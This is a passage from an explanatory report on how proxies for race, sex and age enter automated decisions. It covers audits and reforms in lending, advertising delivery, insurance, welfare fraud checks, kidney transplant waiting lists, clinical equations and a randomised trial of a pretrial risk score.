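In tests that included US mortgage data, Popoola and Sheppard found that models with similar outcomes across groups could still weight the same features substantially differently from group to group. Penalising these differences during training reduced them, with a modest loss of accuracy. But the "reasons" here are numerical contributions, not written explanations, and the matching relies on recorded outcomes, so any bias in those outcomes carries over.

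### From laboratory tests to employers' decisions

None of these hiring experiments observed what happened to real applicants. An employer may use different instructions, combine a model's score with other information or have a recruiter make the final choice. Keita and colleagues note that their simulation had no vacancy, budget or competing applicants.

Researchers have also swapped names on applications to real employers. In one US experiment with more than 83,000 applications, which Keita and colleagues cite, distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. The experiment does not show what part, if any, a language model played in the employers' decisions.

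In June 2026, according to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. The ruling does not establish that the tools discriminated. New York City requires annual independent audits of automated hiring tools. These audits measure how often real applicants from each group are selected, but do not identify which part of an application caused any difference.

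## Evidence from lending, advertising, insurance and welfare checks

In practice, most challenges to proxies have come from lawsuits, journalists and statistical audits. As far as the public documents show, nobody in the nine cases below built an explicit causal model, measured a path-specific effect or tested a system for counterfactual fairness. The cases are therefore evidence about challenging proxies in general, and only indirectly about causal models.

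| Case | What people questioned | How | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstart, consumer loans | Inputs based on applicants' colleges | Public pressure, correlation checks, search for other models | Upstart altered the inputs and its testing |
| Earnest, student loans | Default rate of the applicant's college | State investigation | A settlement banned the input |
| Facebook's audience tool | Age, gender, postcode and similar inputs | Lawsuit | Facebook removed the inputs |
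| Facebook's delivery of housing adverts | Race and gender of the people who saw them | Federal complaint | The company corrected the mix |
| Insurance in the EU | Sex | Court ruling | Insurers had to stop using it |
| Car insurance in Britain | Postcode | Comparison of prices | No ban |
| Dutch student grants | Education type, age, distance from parents | Journalism, then comparison of groups | The agency dropped its risk profile |
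| Amsterdam welfare applications | Wrongful flags in each group | Tests on past and live cases | The city adjusted the model, then abandoned it |
| French family benefits | Inputs linked to poverty | Analysis of code, court challenge | Campaigners went to court in 2024 |

### Upstart's college inputs

Upstart's online platform uses machine learning to approve and price consumer loans for partner banks. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center (SBPC), an advocacy group, argued that Upstart charged people who had attended minority-serving colleges more than similar applicants who had attended other colleges. Upstart disputed this, but after letters from senators and talks with the SBPC and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, it agreed to let Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, examine its model. The firm published four reports, the last of which was *Fair Lending Monitorship of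 Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024).

Before the testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by the average admission test scores of their incoming students and instead grouped them by their graduates' average income. It also adjusted the incomes for "minority-serving" colleges, which it defined as those where at least 80% of students belong to the same racial group. Suppose graduates of these colleges earn $40,000 on average and graduates of other colleges earn $50,000. A minority-serving college whose graduates earn $44,000 is 10% above the average for its type, so the model treats it like a college of the other type whose graduates earn $55,000.

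This removes the average difference between the two types of college without using any applicant's race. But it doesn't help a Black graduate of a mostly white college, or of a college where 79% of students are Black.

The monitor then looked for close proxies, meaning inputs whose predictive value comes solely or largely from their link with a protected attribute. In 2021 Relman Colfax trained models to predict borrowers' race and national origin from all of Upstart's inputs. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), the third report, did the same for sex and age. The accuracy measure below, called F1, runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a model for finding members of a group without wrongly including other people:

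| Attribute | Guessing from group sizes | Best simple model with all Upstart's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Race and national origin | 0.434 | 0.495 |
| Sex | 0.649 | 0.748 |
| Aged 62 or over | 0.062 | 0.557 |

The inputs predicted race poorly and age well. Several individual inputs stood out as predictors of age, including the year of an applicant's latest degree, but none stood out for race or sex.

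To find out why those inputs were useful, the monitor retrained Upstart's model separately on younger and older borrowers, with and without the inputs. Leaving them out made at least one of these models slightly but significantly worse. The inputs therefore gave the model information other than age.

This resembles the check that separated the invented lender from the flood insurer, but it is easy to pass. The invented lender's postcode would pass too, even though most of its predictive value comes from race, which should make it a close proxy under the monitor's own definition.

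The race labels were also estimates based on surnames and addresses, and errors in them would make the inputs look less revealing of race than they are. The monitor acknowledged that the method could not show whether Upstart's model internally combined several inputs into a proxy.

Upstart documented a policy of capping inputs that could reveal age. Under a ten-year cap, for example, a credit account open for 30 years counts the same as one open for ten. At the monitor's suggestion, Upstart made the caps tighter for unconventional inputs.

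### The search for a less discriminatory model

A model without close proxies can still approve one group less often. In early 2021, Upstart's approval rate for Black applicants was less than 90% of its rate for white applicants (the exact figure is confidential). The ratio was still below the monitor's 90% threshold in the third quarter of 2021 and, by Upstart's own figures, in early 2022. All these measurements came after the changes to the college inputs, so the changes had not closed the gap, although they may have narrowed it.

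The monitor next searched for a less discriminatory alternative. It dropped different combinations of inputs from the core of the model, adjusted the training settings each time, and measured accuracy and approval rates. Because any model's future accuracy is uncertain, it treated an alternative as good enough if its error was no more than 10 points higher on Upstart's own scale. Two of the alternatives illustrate the choice:

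| | Milder alternative | Stronger alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Within the monitor's limit | Yes | No |
| Change in number of applicants accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in partners' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Both would have narrowed the approval gap for Black applicants, and the stronger one would have brought every group to at least 90%. The milder one predicted default practically as well as the existing model. Its extra error came from predicting early repayment, which matters to investors but does not indicate whether a borrower can afford the loan.

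The profit figures assume that the existing model predicts perfectly, which it does not. They also leave out applicants whom the models would refuse but who would have repaid.

In a separate test, the monitor trained a standard model and a less discriminatory one on loans made before December 2018. The less discriminatory model's error was 8.9 points higher than the standard model's on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019. A small advantage in accuracy may therefore disappear when the economy or the applicants change. The test was imperfect because data from later years had influenced which inputs the less discriminatory model left out.

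Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished, so it used neither alternative. The monitor instead recommended that Upstart apply the same method to future versions. Upstart adopted most of the recommendation, including a search for alternatives whenever a group's approval rate falls below 90% of the comparison group's. But it rejected the 10-point margin and wanted to compare the two models' accuracy directly, arguing that its partners pay for the most accurate predictions available.

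Relman Colfax considered this disagreement critical. Developers tune the existing model to maximise a particular measure of accuracy, so almost any alternative will score slightly lower. A lender that insists on an equal score will rarely switch models, and the monitor warned that even an elaborate testing programme could then become "window-dressing".

Upstart also proposed using applicants' neighbourhoods as a proxy for disadvantage, so that it could offer disadvantaged applicants lower interest rates. The monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to endorse the plan, but did not say whether they thought it was a good one.

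The oversight ended in March 2024 with the dispute unresolved (Student Borrower Protection Center, *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report*, 2024). Upstart said its own approach could reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor had not verified this. Three years of unusually open auditing produced better procedures but no published figure showing that the approval gap had narrowed.

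### Earnest and the default rates of colleges

In 2025 the student loan company Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million over its lending practices, under an *Assurance of Discontinuance* with the state Attorney General's Office. Earnest denies the state's allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

The disputed input was the *cohort default rate*, a federal statistic on how often a college's former students default on their loans. Earnest used it to score applicants refinancing student debt, and a higher score led to a better interest rate. Staff had chosen the scorecard's inputs and weights by hand. According to the state, the default rate made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to lose points.

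A college's default rate, like a postcode, describes other people. It might predict an applicant's risk because the college does little for its students' job prospects, or because it admits more students from poor families, who have less to fall back on. In the first case, a lender could argue that the college affects the applicant's own ability to repay. In the second, the rate would mostly reflect family background, and two equally well-off applicants should not get different prices because their colleges' rates differ. The settlement banned the input outright, so it did not depend on which explanation was correct.

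*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, says Earnest "will also discontinue use" of the default rate. But according to the settlement, the refinancing model stopped using it on 13 September 2017, so the ban mainly prevents its return. Comparing approvals before and after that change would have been useful, but the settlement doesn't give those figures or state how large the disparity was.

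The default rate may also have influenced decisions after Earnest stopped using it. The state alleges that Earnest designed a later model, for new student loans, at least partly to replicate decisions from the refinancing product. If those decisions included some from before September 2017, the later model could have learned to favour the same applicants without using the default rate as an input. This would be label bias, because the labels would be the lender's own past decisions.

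Rejected applicants had little chance of discovering any of this. Employees who turned down an application chose the official reasons from a drop-down menu, and some versions of the menu left out educational inputs that the models used. If the reason wasn't on the menu, the employee would choose another one.

The broader terms may matter more than the ban on using the default rate and a ranking of colleges. The state alleges that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact. Earnest now has to test them every year, keep records of each model's inputs and results, and report to the state. Annual testing could catch a substitute for the banned inputs, such as average graduate income, which Upstart uses and the ban does not cover.

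Massachusetts based part of its case on a kind of federal disparate impact claim that the CFPB now rejects, but the state also relied on its own consumer protection law.

### Facebook's audience tool without sensitive inputs

One of the clearest tests of removing inputs began with a lawsuit. In 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance and other groups sued Facebook over discrimination in housing adverts. Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool takes a list of people from an advertiser, such as its current customers, and finds other users who resemble them. Under a March 2019 settlement, Facebook built a separate version, Special Ad Audiences, for housing, job and credit adverts. It could not use age, gender, relationship status, religious or political views, school, postcode or the gender a user is interested in.

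In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) tested whether the change worked. They used public voter records to make lists of 10,000 people with a known mix of men and women, gave each list to both tools, and ran the same advert for Google's search engine to the resulting audiences. When the list contained only women, women made up 96.1% of the people who saw the advert through the old tool and 91.2% through the new one. Removing gender and the other fields reduced the skew, measured from an even split, by only about a tenth.

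The results for age were similar. Facebook does not report users' race, so the researchers compared the audiences with large groups of Black and white voters in North Carolina:

| Original list | Tool | Share of Black voters included | Share of white voters included |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Black | Old | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| All Black | New | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| All white | Old | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| All white | New | 10.4% | 35.8% |

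In this comparison, removing the inputs did not reduce the racial skew. When the researchers repeated the comparison with 20 different lists for each race, the new tool was slightly less skewed than the old one. They knew the race of only a small part of each audience, so the evidence on race is weaker than the evidence on gender.

The researchers also acted as an employer looking for people similar to its existing staff. They matched email addresses to about 11,000 Facebook employees and gave the list to the new tool. The job advert went to an audience that was 88% male, compared with 54% when they used a list of random Americans.

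Removing the inputs achieved so little because the tool's task was still to find people like those on the list, and removing more inputs would not change that. If everyone on the list is a woman, any online behaviour that is more common among women helps with this task. In Tschantz's terms, this is capacity-induced use, since the behaviour is useful *because* it reveals gender.

An advert can be shown mostly to men or mostly to women even when its target audience is balanced. When the researchers used an audience built from random users, 72% of the people shown an advert for supermarket jobs were women, and 66% of those shown one for jobs in artificial intelligence were men. Facebook's system decides which members of an audience see each advert, partly by predicting who will respond. The 2019 changes to the audience tool did not change that step.

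### Correcting who sees housing adverts

In June 2022 Meta, Facebook's parent company, settled a federal case over housing adverts. It paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act at the time, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* It also agreed to stop offering Special Ad Audiences for housing adverts and to correct the results of its delivery system directly.

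The correction compares two groups of people. The *eligible audience* consists of everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has recently seen any advert on Meta's platforms. The *actual audience* consists of those who saw this particular advert. For each group g, such as women, let E be its share of the eligible audience's recent advert views and D its share of this advert's views. The mismatch, which the settlement calls variance, is

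½ × (sum over all groups of |E − D|)

Meta agreed to limit the mismatch between the share of housing advert views each group should get and the share it does get. For housing adverts with at least 1,000 views, it agreed to keep the mismatch within 10% by gender for 91.7% of adverts, and by race for 81%. If men and women should each get half the views, but men get 40% and women 60%, the mismatch is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%.

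Meta reduces the mismatch by changing bids. Whenever a user could see an advert, the competing adverts enter an auction, and each one's value is

bid × predicted chance of a response + quality score

Suppose Meta predicts that 2% of women and 1% of men will click on a housing advert, and the quality score is negligible. The advert is then worth twice as much when the user is a woman, so it wins more auctions for women's attention. Doubling the bid for men would cancel the difference. In practice, a machine learning model raises or lowers each bid using the latest mismatch figures and a numerical summary of the user, but not the user's recorded gender or estimated race. Meta estimates users' race from their surname and postcode to measure the mismatch by race, so the correction also depends on proxies.

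Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system from outside. Labelling an advert as housing turns the correction on, so they ran pairs of identical adverts for other things, such as hair products, golf and university courses, and labelled one in each pair as housing. This experiment tested the effect of the correction, but not the causes of the original skew.

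They ran 36 pairs, half to measure race and half to measure gender. The racial mismatch was above 10% in all 18 pairs without the correction, and below 10% in all 18 with it, including 15 below 5%. The gender mismatch was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs without the correction.

Outsiders cannot see the share of views Meta is aiming for, so the researchers estimated it by averaging the results of the corrected adverts. This is a weakness, because those adverts were bound to look fairly close to their own average. But it cannot explain the whole improvement, since 60% to 65% of the people who saw the hair product advert were Black without the correction, and 43% to 44% were with it.

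On average, a corrected advert reached 9.8% fewer people for the same budget, and each person cost the advertiser 12% more to reach. In four of six tests with the hair product advert, both groups being compared saw less of it, which Imana and colleagues call levelling down. They also tried dividing an advertiser's budget between groups. This reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's method, so the loss was avoidable.

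The settlement's targets also leave gaps:

- They count views, not people. An advert that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has a perfect gender balance.
- They count adverts, whatever their size. In a sample of political adverts, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views. If housing adverts are similar, Meta could meet the racial target while leaving most views uncorrected. The researchers do not claim that it does.
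- They take the advertiser's choice of audience as given. If an advertiser starts with a list that is 90% white, a perfectly corrected advert will go mostly to white people.

The legally binding targets apply only to housing adverts. Meta voluntarily extended the correction to job and credit adverts, but it seems much weaker there. When the researchers labelled the hair product advert as a job or credit advert, 55% to 60% of its audience was Black, which was closer to the uncorrected result than to the housing result.

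Meta proposed a consultancy, Guidehouse, to check compliance, and the government accepted it. Imana and colleagues note that Meta also pays Guidehouse, which works from figures Meta supplies and does not run its own test adverts. When the Justice Department announced the targets in 2023, it said that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026.

### Removing inputs compared with correcting outcomes

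Facebook has tried both removing inputs and correcting outcomes, so a rough comparison is possible. Removing inputs cut the share of women in the most skewed audience by about 5 percentage points. Correcting outcomes cut the share of Black people in the hair product advert's audience by roughly 16 to 22 points, bringing it close to the estimated target. The difference is large, although the two tests covered different stages of advertising and the figures do not measure the same thing.

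Correcting the outcome worked without anyone having to identify the proxies or explain the skew. It would have worked equally well whether women clicked more often or competing advertisers had outbid the housing advert for male viewers. But someone has to decide what the right outcome is, and the company can then focus on the exact quantity in the agreement, as the gap between views and people shows.

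The method is also hard to transfer to lending. Meta can show a housing advert to more Black users without denying anyone the flat, but a lender that raised its scores for one racial group would probably commit disparate treatment. The lender would also have to decide how much of an approval gap reflects real differences in the ability to repay, a question that hardly arises with adverts. Upstart's monitor avoided the disparate treatment problem by choosing between models that all ignored race and using race only to compare their results.

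A causal analysis would have been most useful before Facebook changed its audience tool in 2019. Facebook could have used a simple graph, with arrows from gender to online behaviour and from behaviour to the tool's output, to predict that deleting gender would leave most of the skew. The graph would not have shown how large the remaining skew would be.

### Sex and postcodes in insurance

Facebook removed its inputs under a private settlement, but the EU's *Test-Achats* ruling applied to a whole market. It barred insurers from using sex to set premiums for new contracts from 21 December 2012. They could still use the type of car and the driver's occupation and record.

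Other inputs can partly reproduce the effect of a banned one. Suppose young men cost a car insurer £900 a year on average and young women £500. Half the customers are plumbers, 90% of them men, and half are nurses, 90% of them women. The job itself has no effect on driving, so an insurer that knows each customer's sex has no reason to consider their job. If the insurer can't use sex, it prices by job instead, charging plumbers £860 and nurses £540. The average man then pays £828 and the average woman £572, which leaves 64% of the original £400 gap. A female plumber now pays £860, although she costs the insurer no more than a female nurse.

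Something like this may have happened in Britain. Stephen McDonald, an economist at Newcastle University, studied car insurance quotes from before and after the ban on using sex to set prices. He found signs that after the ban, young drivers in male-dominated occupations faced higher prices relative to those in female-dominated ones. Tschantz's *substitution* requires this kind of evidence, which shows an input gaining influence when the protected attribute becomes unavailable. The comparison needs data from before the ban, which is a good reason to collect prices before removing an input.

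The ban did not aim to make men and women pay the same on average. Men who drive more powerful cars or have more convictions can still pay more, so a remaining gap does not by itself show that insurers are evading the rule.

The evidence on postcodes and ethnicity is more disputed. In 2022 the British charity Citizens Advice reported that car insurance prices were higher in areas where many residents were people of colour, and that differences in crime, accidents and deprivation did not explain the gap. Insurers replied that they do not use ethnicity and that location predicts claims. Both could be right, because prices can reflect real claims costs and still be higher on average for one group.

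An auditor could investigate further by comparing claims in different postcodes among drivers of the same ethnicity, the same check that distinguished the flood insurer from the invented lender. But few organisations have both the insurers' claims data and the data on drivers' ethnicity that this requires.

### Fraud checks on students and benefit claimants

Welfare agencies use risk scores to choose whom to investigate. An honest claimant gains nothing from being investigated and may lose money if the investigator makes a mistake.

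The Dutch agency DUO pays larger grants to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023 it used a risk profile to decide whose addresses to check. Students got a higher risk score if they were younger, attended vocational education or lived close to their parents. The profile did not use ethnicity. In 2023 journalists reported that the students accused of fraud were overwhelmingly from migrant families, and outside investigators later confirmed that the profile had selected students with a migration background more often. DUO stopped using it. The government apologised in 2024 and later decided to compensate more than 10,000 students.

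Distance from parents looks relevant because a student who secretly lives at home may well have registered at an address nearby. But a student whose family lives in a university city also has an honest reason to live close to them, and many migrant families live in large cities. To separate these explanations, DUO would have needed to know whether distance predicted fraud among students from similar families. It could not learn this from its own checks alone, because it mostly visited students the profile had already selected. Checks on a random sample would have provided the comparison.

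Amsterdam took far more care with Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications to investigate further. The city left out sensitive characteristics and tested the model for bias before using it. According to a 2025 investigation by Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*, the first version wrongly flagged migrants more often than other applicants. The developers gave some past cases more weight in training, which largely removed the difference in the test data. In a live pilot in 2023, the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The city then abandoned the project.

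The correction may have suited past applicants but not the new ones. The error would then change direction instead of disappearing, as it did when the lender subtracted too much for neighbourhood deprivation. Chance may also have contributed, because a short pilot produces few wrongful flags in each group. In either case, the pilot revealed something that the tests on past data had missed, before the city had adopted the model permanently.

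In France, the dispute is partly about whether it is legitimate to use certain inputs even when they predict payment errors. The national family benefits agency, CNAF, scores households to decide whose payments to check. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained the code for older versions of the scoring system and found that a low income, unemployment and certain disability benefits raised a household's score. In October 2024, the group joined Amnesty International and other organisations in asking France's highest administrative court to stop the system.

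These inputs may predict overpayments because people with unstable incomes have to report changes more often and receive benefits with more complicated rules, so they make more mistakes. A causal graph would then have arrows from poverty to complexity and from complexity to errors. An agency could accept that path as a justification for more checks. It could also simplify the rules, which would reduce the errors without investigating anyone.

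## Evidence from health care, courts and child welfare

By the time the study of the health-cost algorithm appeared in October 2019, the researchers had tested a better label with the manufacturer. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* notes that the study did not name the product. But later that month, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group about its program Impact Pro. In the letter, quoted in Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*, they told the company to show that the program did not discriminate or to stop using it. UnitedHealth defended the product, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019).

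All this happened within weeks, which was too soon to show whether more Black patients would enrol in care programmes or become healthier. A hospital could test this by offering places to a random half of the patients selected only under the new label, then comparing the two halves' later emergency visits.

Other changes in health care, courts and child welfare have left stronger evidence. The table ranks it by study design, strongest first:

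| Design | What researchers compared | Did anyone change a proxy? |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Judges with and without a pretrial risk score | No |
| Randomised trial | Child protection staff with and without a risk score | No |
| Before and after a policy | Kidney transplants before and after hospitals stopped using race and restored lost waiting time | Yes |
| Simulation on past records | Cancer and lung assessments with and without race | Only on paper |
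| Simulation on past records | A child welfare tool alone and the decisions of staff who used it | No |

A randomised trial assigns cases to the new treatment by chance, so other differences should roughly even out. In a before-and-after comparison, an apparent effect of the policy may come from something else that changed at the same time. A simulation shows what a model would recommend, but not how doctors, patients or judges would respond.

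Both randomised trials tested whether people decide differently when they see a score, but neither tested a score with better inputs or a better label. The kidney evidence has a weaker design but comes closer to showing what happens when an institution stops using a questionable proxy.

### Race in kidney tests

Doctors usually estimate kidney function from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys filter out. The estimate, called eGFR, falls as the kidneys fail. In the United States, transplant candidates can start to build up waiting time once their eGFR drops to 20 or they begin dialysis, and more waiting time brings higher priority. As *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains, an estimate that is too high can therefore delay when a patient starts to build up waiting time.

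HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* says studies in the 1990s found more creatinine in the blood of Black participants, which researchers attributed to greater muscle mass. HCPLive also reports that two widely used formulas therefore multiplied Black patients' kidney function estimates by 1.210 and 1.159. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) says the studies included few Black patients and calls the theory behind the adjustment false.

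The reasoning behind the formulas had this causal graph:

Kidney function → Creatinine ← Muscle mass

The formulas did not include muscle mass, so they used race, the protected attribute, as a proxy for it. A frail Black patient got the full adjustment, while a muscular white patient got none.

Suppose a Black patient's eGFR is 20 before the adjustment and falls by 2 points a year. Multiplying 20 by 1.159 gives about 23, so the patient does not yet qualify. The adjusted figure falls to 20 only when the unadjusted one falls to about 17.3 (20 / 1.159), which takes another 16 months. With the larger multiplier, the delay is 21 months.

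The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for US waiting lists, banned race from these formulas on 27 July 2022. Hospitals could choose any formula without a race-based variable, according to Lyden, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*. A second policy, which took effect on 5 January 2023, dealt with time that Black candidates had already lost (UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation* announced it). For each Black candidate on its list, a hospital had to:

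1. Search old medical records for kidney tests.
2. Recalculate the results without race.
3. Find the earliest date on which the candidate would have qualified.
4. Ask the network to count waiting time from that date.

This counterfactual about an individual avoids the usual objections because it changes only the formula, not the patient's race or life history. The recorded creatinine then determines the answer, so nobody has to guess at background factors.

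### What happened to transplants

Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues studied 181,314 transplant candidates, HealthDay (2026) reports. By June 2025, hospitals had obtained waiting-time credit for 21,119 people, 7,484 of whom had received a kidney. The credit totalled 51,061 years, with a median of 1.7 years and an average of 2.4 years per person.

The researchers used an *interrupted time series*, which extends the trend from before a policy and measures how far later results depart from it. The transplant rate rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings for Black candidates and by a statistically insignificant 0.6 for everyone else. This difference makes the policy a more likely cause, because a change such as an increase in donated kidneys should have helped both groups. Boston Medical Center's *New study finds early success in a nationwide intervention* adds that rates rose for Black candidates whether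 they joined the list before or after starting dialysis.

After the jump, rates fell by 0.1 per 1,000 listings each month. They fell equally fast for other candidates, so the relative improvement seems to have lasted, although HCPLive describes the gains as stalling. Some levelling-off should also be expected, because a hospital can credit a past delay only once.

The physician L. Ebony Boulware concluded in a commentary, quoted by the Inquirer, that the policy did not appear to harm people of other races. That may be too optimistic, because credits change people's places in the queue but do not increase the supply of kidneys. Black candidates made up 31% of those in the study, so if each of their extra transplants had displaced one for somebody else, the rate for other candidates would have been about 2.4 per 1,000 listings lower than otherwise. The study found no such fall, but growth in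 the supply of kidneys could have hidden it.

*2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Li, 2024) compared the two years before the July 2022 ban with the two years after it. Among Black candidates joining the list, the share who had not yet started dialysis rose from 25.4% to 28.6%. The Black share of all transplants rose from 28.4% to 30.2%. The waiting-time credits began about five months into the later period, so these figures combine the effects of the ban and the credits.

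The report also gives the chance of receiving a kidney from a deceased donor within a year of joining the list:

| Candidates | Joined in the year before the ban | Joined in the year after |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 23.7% | 26.9% |
| White | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Hispanic | 23.0% | 23.9% |
| Asian | 18.0% | 21.3% |

Something besides the reforms probably contributed to the increase for Black candidates, because the increase was equally large for Asian candidates, whose estimates the formulas had never multiplied. Deaths on the waiting list fell by 17% among Black candidates, but by 19% among white and 29% among Hispanic candidates, and Li acknowledges that the policy may not be the reason. There is therefore fairly good evidence that the reforms improved access to transplants, but no comparable evidence yet that they saved lives.

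Only about a third of Black candidates received any credit. In *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting*, Glasgow (2026) reports Jesse Schold's finding that the share varied between transplant centres. Some centres may have searched harder for old records. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* found that 109 of 274 eligible patients at one centre received credit, while 104 lacked the necessary laboratory results.

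Schold points out that patients with better access to care probably had more old test results. People who rarely saw a doctor before their kidneys failed may therefore be the least able to prove that the formula delayed them. The health-cost algorithm had a similar flaw because it relied on records that reflected unequal access to care.

### When using race makes up for worse records

More specialties and institutions are giving up clinical tools that use race, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026). But removing race can also disadvantage Black patients. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) gives an example from colorectal cancer, based on a study of 77,836 adults in the south-eastern United States, 69% of them Black, who had never had the disease.

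A family history of colorectal cancer normally signals a higher risk. It raised the odds of developing the disease within ten years by 74% among white participants but made no detectable difference among Black participants, probably because their recorded histories were less complete. Only 5.9% of Black participants reported an affected relative, compared with 8.4% of white participants, although Black participants developed the disease slightly more often. Black participants were also less likely to know their family history.

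The researchers trained one model without race and another that used race and let the weight on family history differ between racial groups. The table shows the odds of cancer for otherwise similar people, relative to a baseline of 1. The baseline is a white participant with no recorded family history in the first two rows, and any participant with no recorded family history in the last row.

| | No recorded family history | Recorded family history |
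|---|---|---|
| White participant, model using race | 1 | 1.80 |
| Black participant, model using race | 1.38 | 1.40 |
| Any participant, blind model | 1 | 1.26 |

The race-blind model treats a blank family history as the same sign of low risk for everyone, so it underestimates the risk of many Black participants. Among the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, 66.1% were Black under the blind model and 74.4% under the model that used race. If doctors relied on the blind model, they might offer screening to fewer Black patients.

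Adjusting for race improved accuracy only slightly. In pairs of Black participants where only one developed cancer, the race-blind model gave that person the higher risk score 60.8% of the time, compared with 61.1% for the race-adjusted model. The race adjustment also reflects differences in screening, access to care and environment, so poor family history records explain only part of it. Better records would fix that part more directly, but a clinic can't obtain them by retraining a model.

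Using race had the opposite effect in the earlier experiment with the health-cost data, where it widened the gap in illness between Black and white patients with the same score. Race helped the cancer model give less weight to an unreliable input, but it helped the cost model reproduce the bias in its label. The kidney formulas used race because of a doubtful assumption about muscle. To tell these cases apart, a reviewer has to know what race is standing in for and which variable is wrong, because the lists of inputs show only that all three used race.

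### Mixed effects in lung tests

Lung tests compare the amount of air a person can breathe out with a normal value for someone of the same age, sex and height. Older equations for the normal value also used race, and usually gave a lower value for Black patients. Suppose a Black man breathes out 3 litres, and his normal value is 3.6 litres if the equation uses race and 4 litres if it does not. His result is then 83% of normal under the older equation and 75% under the newer one. A doctor who applies a cut-off of 80% would consider his lungs impaired only under the newer equation.

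The American Thoracic Society recommended race-neutral lung function equations in 2023. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* explains that using race had not improved predictions of clinical events and could lead doctors to underestimate lung disease in Black patients. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* summarises many studies in which the new equations classed lung function as abnormal in more Black patients and fewer white patients. The new equations predicted breathlessness, quality of life and death at least as well as the old ones.

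Whether an abnormal result helps a patient depends on its use. Mass General Brigham, a hospital system that has switched to the new equations, says the old ones may have caused disability payments to be underestimated. But a result that entitles a Black veteran to a larger payment could also disqualify a Black applicant from becoming a firefighter, or lead a surgeon not to remove a tumour. Projections from national survey data suggest that the change could raise payments to Black veterans by about $1.1 billion a year and nearly double the share of Black adults with dusty or smoky jobs who fail the lung standard for firefighters.

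### Fairness among people who would respond alike

In court, a judge's decision can change the outcome later used to evaluate it. If a judge detains someone who then commits no crime, the person may have been harmless, or detention may have prevented a crime. Equalized odds does not distinguish these cases because it uses only the recorded outcome.

Kosuke Imai and Zhichao Jiang proposed a criterion called *principal fairness* to separate them. People who would respond to the decision in the same way should have the same chance of a favourable decision, whatever their group. Write D = 1 for release, Y(1) for whether someone would commit a crime if released, and Y(0) for whether they would do so if detained. The condition is

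Pr(D = 1 | Y(0), Y(1), A = 0) = Pr(D = 1 | Y(0), Y(1), A = 1)

for every combination of Y(0) and Y(1). Suppose a court sees 100 people from each of two groups:

| | Would not offend either way | Would offend only if released |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Group 1 | 60 | 40 |

An unusually perceptive judge releases everyone in the first column and detains everyone in the second, which satisfies principal fairness. Nobody offends, so all 200 people have the same recorded outcome. But the judge released 80% of group 0 and only 60% of group 1, so the decisions fail both equalized odds and demographic parity.

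Principal fairness avoids the dispute over what it means to change someone's race, because the comparison changes only the judge's decision. However, nobody can observe the same person both released and detained. The criterion also takes people's responses to the decision as given, even if discrimination in housing or work helped produce them. The theorem that showed the college's policies were strongly dominated would also apply to a court that enforced the criterion exactly, but researchers can still use the criterion to measure how a court behaves.

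### A randomised trial of a pretrial score

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) used principal fairness in a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest, the county's judges decide whether to require cash bail or release the person on a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court.

The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores the risk that someone will miss a court date, commit a crime or commit a violent crime. It uses nine factors from the person's criminal history, together with age, but not race or sex. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation, which the judge may ignore.

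A court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived. The judge received the PSA only if the case number ended in an even digit. Prosecutors did not know which number was next, so they could not choose which cases the judge would see with a score. The published results cover 1,891 people from the first year of the trial, whom the researchers followed for 12 months.

The judges used signature bonds in 74.8% of cases without the PSA and 74.4% with it. The published counts give these figures for each group:

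| Share given a signature bond | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 75.9% | 73.4% |
| Non-white men | 71.3% | 70.1% |
| White women | 79.1% | 79.4% |
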